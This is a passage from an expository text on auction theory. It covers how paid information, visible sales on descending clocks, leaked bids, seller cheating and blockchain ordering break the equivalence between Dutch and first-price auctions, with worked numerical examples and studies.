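In some sales a bidder can also pay for information about what a rival knows. Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, shows that this can make a first-price auction inefficient even when the bidders are alike. Two bidders each have a private signal drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each values the object at their own signal plus a fraction of the rival's. The bidder with the higher signal should therefore get it. Before bidding, each can pay for a chance to see a noisy reading of the other's signal.

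Any symmetric equilibrium in which bidders do not randomise must sometimes give the object to the bidder with the lower signal, though Tian does not prove that such an equilibrium exists. If the bidder with the higher signal always won, bids would have to depend only on the bidders' own signals, since a misleading reading could otherwise reverse their order. Nobody would then pay for readings, because readings would not affect bids. But if nobody bought any, a bidder could gain by buying a small chance of one and adjusting the bid to it, because the first small purchase costs next to nothing, so this could not be an equilibrium. The second-price auction does have an efficient equilibrium, in which neither bidder buys a reading.

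Tian compares these two sealed formats and does not discuss the Dutch auction. If bidders must buy their readings before the price starts to fall, the Dutch auction is again equivalent to the first-price auction and has the same problem. If they can buy readings while the price falls, the proof does not apply.

Such information can also break revenue equivalence. In the earlier example of an oil field worth the sum of two independent surveys, the seller earned 0.67 on average in every standard format. Tian shows that if each company can secretly see the other's survey for free, the first-price auction has an equilibrium in which both companies look and bid the field's full value, so the seller earns 1.00 on average. The second-price auction still has an equilibrium in which neither company looks and the seller earns 0.67.

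### Several objects on one clock

Bidders can also receive useful news without paying for it, if the seller has several identical objects and lets the price keep falling after each sale. Suppose there are two objects and three bidders, who each want one and have independent private values from 0 to 1. In the sealed version, the two highest bidders win and pay their own bids. The equilibrium bid is

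b(v) = v(3 − 2v) / [3(2 − v)],

so Ada, with a value of 0.60, bids 0.257.

Suppose all three bidders use these numbers as stopping prices on a clock, and the price has reached 0.30. A bidder with a value of 0.75 would buy at this price. Ada can buy now and gain 0.30, or wait until the price falls to 0.257 and gain 0.343 if an object is left.

| When the price is 0.30 | Chance of getting an object at 0.257 | Average gain from waiting | Gain from buying now |
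|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has bought | 96% | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Somebody has just bought | 80% | 0.274 | 0.300 |

While both objects are unsold, Ada misses out only if both rivals have values above 0.60. After the first sale, she misses out if the one remaining rival has a value above 0.60, so she abandons her plan and presses at once. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction does not learn of the first sale, so cannot react to it.

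The remaining rival may press at the same moment. If so, the seller has to draw lots, and the bidder with the lower value may win. Bidders who foresee this choose different stopping prices from the start, but Gretschko, Rasch and Wambach (2014), in *On the strictly descending multi-unit auction*, prove that no symmetric equilibrium always gives the objects to the bidders who value them most. The sealed version does give the objects to those bidders, and Gretschko (2012), in *The failure of the revenue equivalence principle*, concludes that it also raises more revenue. He points out that others, including Krishna in his textbook, had treated bidding in the two formats as the same because they overlooked that bidders revise their beliefs after a sale.

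Sellers use such clocks anyway, for example in fish markets near Valencia. One reason, according to Martínez-Pardina and Romeu (2011) in *The case for multi-unit single-run descending-price auctions*, is that a clock that never goes back up can be faster than an efficient alternative and produce steadier prices.

News of a sale matters only under some pricing rules. *Information Effects in Multi-Unit Dutch Auctions* (Buchanan, Gjerstad and Porter, 2012) studies a Dutch clock auction in which all buyers pay the price at which the last object sells. If values are independent and uniformly distributed and everyone knows the number of bidders, nobody has a reason to change plans after a sale. Ada's stopping price affects what she pays only if she takes the last object, and she can plan for that case from the beginning. With two objects and three bidders, she stops at half her value whether or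 not she has seen a sale.

If bidders do not know how many rivals they have, an early sale suggests a large group and a long silence suggests a small one, so they revise their stopping prices as the clock runs. Buchanan and colleagues tested this with 128 participants, who bid for three objects in groups of four or eight. Average prices, in tokens, were:

| | Sales visible | Sales hidden |
|---|---|---|
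| Number of bidders known | 41.2 | 38.2 |
| Number of bidders unknown | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In theory, showing the sales should lower prices in the second row and not change them in the first. Prices clearly fell in the second row. They rose in the first, but this could be chance, because prices there varied much more between sessions.

If the seller hides each sale until the last object is sold, stopping prices again match sealed bids under either pricing rule. Kleinberg and colleagues also need to keep buyers from learning when others have bought in order to extend their theorem to several identical objects.

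## A seller who leaks bids or breaks the rules

A sealed bid is equivalent to a stopping price in a Dutch auction only if no bidder sees a rival's bid before making their own. In a first-price auction this depends on the seller, whose staff hold every bid before anyone chooses a winner and could leak them. A Dutch auction doesn't carry this risk because the first bid ends it.

### One leaked bid

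In the piano auction, Ada, Ben and Chloe value the piano at 90, 75 and 30 dollars and submit sealed bids of 60, 50 and 20. Suppose a corrupt clerk at the school opens the envelopes early, shows one bidder the highest rival bid, and lets that bidder replace their own.

| Who sees the highest rival bid | New bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | Ada | 60 |
| Ada | 51 | Ada | 51 |
| Ben | 61 | Ben | 61 |
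| Chloe | 20, unchanged | Ada | 60 |

If the clerk favours Ben, the piano goes to the wrong bidder. Once he knows the rival bids, Ben can plan to bid a dollar more than the highest if that leaves him a gain. He can't do this in a Dutch auction, because he learns Ada's price only when she has bought the piano. The leak therefore breaks strategic equivalence, whatever the bidders' values or attitudes to risk.

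Some sellers grant the same advantage openly, for example through a right of first refusal, which is common between landlords and tenants (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*).

### How bidders respond to a leak

Now suppose Ada and Chloe know that Ben will see the higher of their bids. All three values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Ada and Chloe still bid two-thirds of their values, as they would without the leak. A bid of 60 from Ada beats Ben if his value is below 90 without the leak, but only if it is below 60 with the leak. The leak cuts her chance of winning by a third at every bid she might sensibly make (from 81% to 54% for a bid of 60), so her best bid stays the same.

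| Average over many sales | No leak | Ben sees the higher bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Ben's gain | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Ada's gain, and also Chloe's | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Sales in which the winner does not have the highest value | 0% | 22% |

The leak doubles Ben's average gain, so he could pay the clerk up to 8 dollars a sale. The school loses almost 6 dollars a sale, because Ben no longer bids more than he needs to.

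With other distributions, bidders do change their bids. In an example from Häfner and colleagues, two bidders have values of at least 0.5 that are mostly low but occasionally very high, and each is convinced that the other will see their bid.

| Value | Bid without leaks | Bid if expecting a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.57 |

Without leaks, nobody in this example bids more than 1.50, however high their value, so a higher bid would be pointless. But a rival who sees a bid will beat it whenever their own value is higher, and values have no upper limit, so fear of a leak can raise bids. If that fear is unfounded, the seller's average price rises from 0.83 to 0.94. The seller cannot count on this gain, because no auction can average more than 0.83 if the bidders' beliefs about leaks are accurate. With some other distributions of values, bidders who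 expect a leak bid slightly less than usual.

### An auction that leaks cannot change

Häfner and colleagues start from an equilibrium without leaks, then let some bidders see others' simultaneous moves and let bidders be unsure who can see whom. They call the auction *leakage-proof* if, for every such pattern of leaks and uncertainty, it has an equilibrium in which everybody plays as before. A second-price auction with private values passes this test, because seeing a rival's bid gives nobody a reason to stop bidding their full value. A first-price auction can fail it, as the piano sale does.

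Even a Dutch clock auction can leak a bid if several bidders may press at the same price. If the price falls in 10-dollar steps, Ada may press at 60 dollars while Ben plans to wait for 50. If Ben sees her reach for the button, he can press too and hope to win the tie-break.

Häfner and colleagues avoid this by asking one bidder at a time. For each value a bidder might have, the seller calculates an index of how much selling to a bidder with that value adds to average revenue. The seller lists every combination of bidder and index that ranks above keeping the object, from the highest index to the lowest, and breaks ties by a fixed order of priority. The seller then goes down the list, offering the object to the bidder in each entry at a price calculated in advance. The first acceptance ends the sale, and everybody can see each refusal.

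Suppose Ada and Ben each value an object at 1 or 2, with equal chances, and Ada has priority. The seller offers it to Ada for 1.50, then to Ben for 2, and then to Ada again for 1. If Ada's value is 2, she gains 0.50 by accepting the first offer. If she refuses, there is a 50% chance that Ben will also refuse and she will gain 1. Her average gain is therefore 0.50 either way, so she is willing to accept the first offer. The average price is 1.50, the most that any auction could earn from these bidders. The seller has nothing to leak to Ben, who already knows that Ada refused, because that is the only move she has made. The price can rise between offers here because there are only two possible values. If there were many closely spaced values and the bidders were similar, it would fall much as it does in an ordinary Dutch auction.

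Häfner and colleagues prove that, when bidders are risk-neutral and have independent private values, leaks do not lower the highest average revenue a seller can achieve. Their Dutch auction reaches that maximum under every pattern of leaks, even when a bidder's index does not always rise with their value. In that case, a second-price auction with a minimum price may earn less.

### A seller who wants more revenue

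A seller can also cheat without leaking anything. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study a seller who contacts each bidder separately, as if by telephone. The seller may break the rules if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is *credible* if no such deviation would raise the seller's average revenue.

The second-price auction is not credible. If Ada bids 90, the seller can claim that the second-highest bid was 89, and she cannot tell whether this is true. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

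In a first-price auction, the seller cannot charge anyone more than they bid, so the seller earns the most by following the rules and selling to the highest bidder. Akbarpour and Li prove that no other sealed-bid auction is both credible and revenue-maximising. If the winner's payment depended on the other bids, the seller could raise it by misreporting them. The proof assumes that bidders' private values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution and that only the winner pays.

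They conclude in a short note that the Dutch auction is credible too. If Ada accepts a price of 60, she knows the piano is hers and would notice if she did not get it. The seller cannot make a bidder pay more than their stopping price without being detected, and an honest seller already receives the highest stopping price.

Credibility does not protect the school from its clerk, because the clerk wants a bribe rather than revenue and Ben knows about the leak. A first-price auction can therefore be credible even if the clerk leaks bids. Ada could catch the clerk more easily in a Dutch auction. If she loses a sealed-bid sale with a bid of 60, she will assume somebody bid more. If she accepts 60 in a Dutch auction and the clerk then sells to Ben for 61, she knows the clerk has cheated her.

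### A seller with a secret minimum price

Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders know which minimum price is best for the seller. In practice, that price depends on what the object is worth to the seller, which bidders may not know. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the revenue-maximising first-price auction is not credible when bidders don't know the object's worth to the seller.

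In one example, two bidders each value an object at 1 or 2, with equal chances, and giving it up costs the seller either 0 or 0.70. The seller's best minimum price is 1 if the cost is 0 and 2 if it is 0.70. When the minimum is 1, a bidder who values the object at 2 bids 1.67.

Suppose a seller with no cost has received a bid of 1.67 from Ada. An honest seller would tell Ben the minimum is 1 and end up with 1.67 whatever Ben bid. A dishonest seller tells him it is 2. Half the time Ben pays 2, and otherwise the seller still has Ada's bid, so the average is 1.83. Neither bidder can detect the lie. But once Ada expects it, she bids less, and the seller ends up worse off than under a guaranteed honest sale.

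This trick fails in a Dutch auction, because Ada's acceptance ends the sale before the seller can use it against Ben. But Banchio and colleagues found another, in which the seller waits until every other bidder has refused, then pretends to have a low cost and offers Ben prices below the proper minimum. Ben does not know that he is the only one left, so he still acts as though a rival might buy first. The revenue-maximising Dutch auction may therefore not be credible either, although the English auction is.

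Bidders who suspect the seller have to guard against different tricks in the two formats, and their sealed bids may differ from the prices at which they would stop a Dutch auction. Publicly announcing the minimum price makes the first-price auction credible again, unless the seller colludes with a bidder before the announcement.

### Vickrey on fake bids and bribes

Akbarpour and Li credit Vickrey with observing that the first-price auction is self-policing. In 1961 he wrote, more cautiously, that the second-price method might not be "automatically self-policing to quite the same extent", but that there should be "no real difficulty".

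Vickrey proposed showing the winner the second-highest bid as proof of the price. A seller could still plant a late bid just below the top one, so he wanted bidders to send their bids to a trustworthy holder, who would certify them and pass them all to the seller at once. He also wanted governments and large companies to publish the final terms when they were the sellers, because their agents might not serve their interests.

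Vickrey admitted that these precautions would not stop one kind of bribery. The agent and the top bidder could show the runner-up the top bid, offer a "quieting douceur" (a bribe), and set the price at the third-highest bid. In the second-price piano sale, the bids are 90, 75 and 30 dollars. If Ben keeps quiet, Ada pays 30 instead of 75, which leaves 45 dollars for her, Ben and the agent to share. Ben would lose anyway, so he has little reason to refuse. Vickrey called this a serious disadvantage of the second-price method if sellers could not prevent it.

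Removing Ben's bid from a first-price auction would not help Ada unless she could also lower her own. Vickrey did not discuss leaks in first-price sales, but the trustworthy bid holder he proposed would prevent them too.

### Bids on a public blockchain

A blockchain is a public record of transactions kept jointly by many computers, which add new transactions in batches called blocks. *Open vs. Sealed* examines sales on the Ethereum blockchain in which traders pay for the chance to profit from the order of transactions within a block. In a sandwich attack, for example, a trader sees someone else's pending purchase of a digital token, buys the token just before that purchase goes through, and sells just after it has raised the price.

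The data cover 2.2 million transactions from September 2024 to August 2025, worth $168.5 million to traders before they paid for their place in the block. Half were worth about $3 or less, and the top 1% accounted for 68% of the total value.

| Type of transaction | Total value, in millions of dollars | Number | Average share paid away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | 66.5 | 891,000 | 95% |
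| Arbitrage between exchanges | 52.6 | 915,000 | 67% |
| Trades placed right after another person's trade | 28.2 | 406,000 | 76% |
| Forced sales of borrowers' collateral | 21.2 | 4,800 | 68% |

Traders watch the same markets, so an opportunity that is valuable to one is probably valuable to others. *Open vs. Sealed* models this with correlated private values. With five bidders, the average prices in dollars are:

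| Format | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and first-price | 30.06 | 51.10 |
| English and second-price | 30.02 | 59.87 |

The study treats the Dutch and first-price auctions as equivalent even when values are correlated, so its simulation calculates a single revenue figure for both and does not test whether their revenues match.

The study applies gaps like the one in the last column to the 101.3 million dollars that traders paid, and estimates that sealed first-price sales cost the sellers up to 10 to 18 million dollars. It recommends English or second-price auctions only where bidders trust the auctioneer, because a dishonest one could plant a bid just below the winner's. Where they don't, it suggests a first-price or Dutch auction, which are interchangeable only if bids stay secret.

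Bids are hard to keep secret on a blockchain. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) explains that they wait in a public pool, where anyone can read them. A single participant, the proposer, then decides what goes into the next block, and can leave out some bids and add another after reading them.

A leak can do far more damage when the object is worth the same to everybody than it does in the piano sale. *Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2025) considers two traders bidding for an asset whose price keeps moving. Suppose Ada bids 95 dollars, and Ben sees both her bid and slightly later price information. If the asset now looks worth 100, he bids a cent more than she did. If it looks worth 90, he lets her win. Ada wins only when she has overpaid, so she has no reason to bid. The auction unravels however small Ben's information advantage is, but only if he can see her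 bid.

Encryption can partly replace Vickrey's trustworthy holder. *Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing* (2024) describes systems in which bidders submit encrypted bids that stay unreadable until all the bids are in. Encryption alone does not stop a proposer from leaving bids out.

An ordinary Dutch auction also has this problem, because acceptances wait in the public pool too. If Ada accepts a price of 60, Ben can see her message and pay to have his own acceptance placed ahead of it. The design of Häfner and colleagues would prevent this, since only Ada could accept the offer made to her. But if the offer were valid for only one block, the proposer could still make her miss it by leaving her acceptance out of that block.
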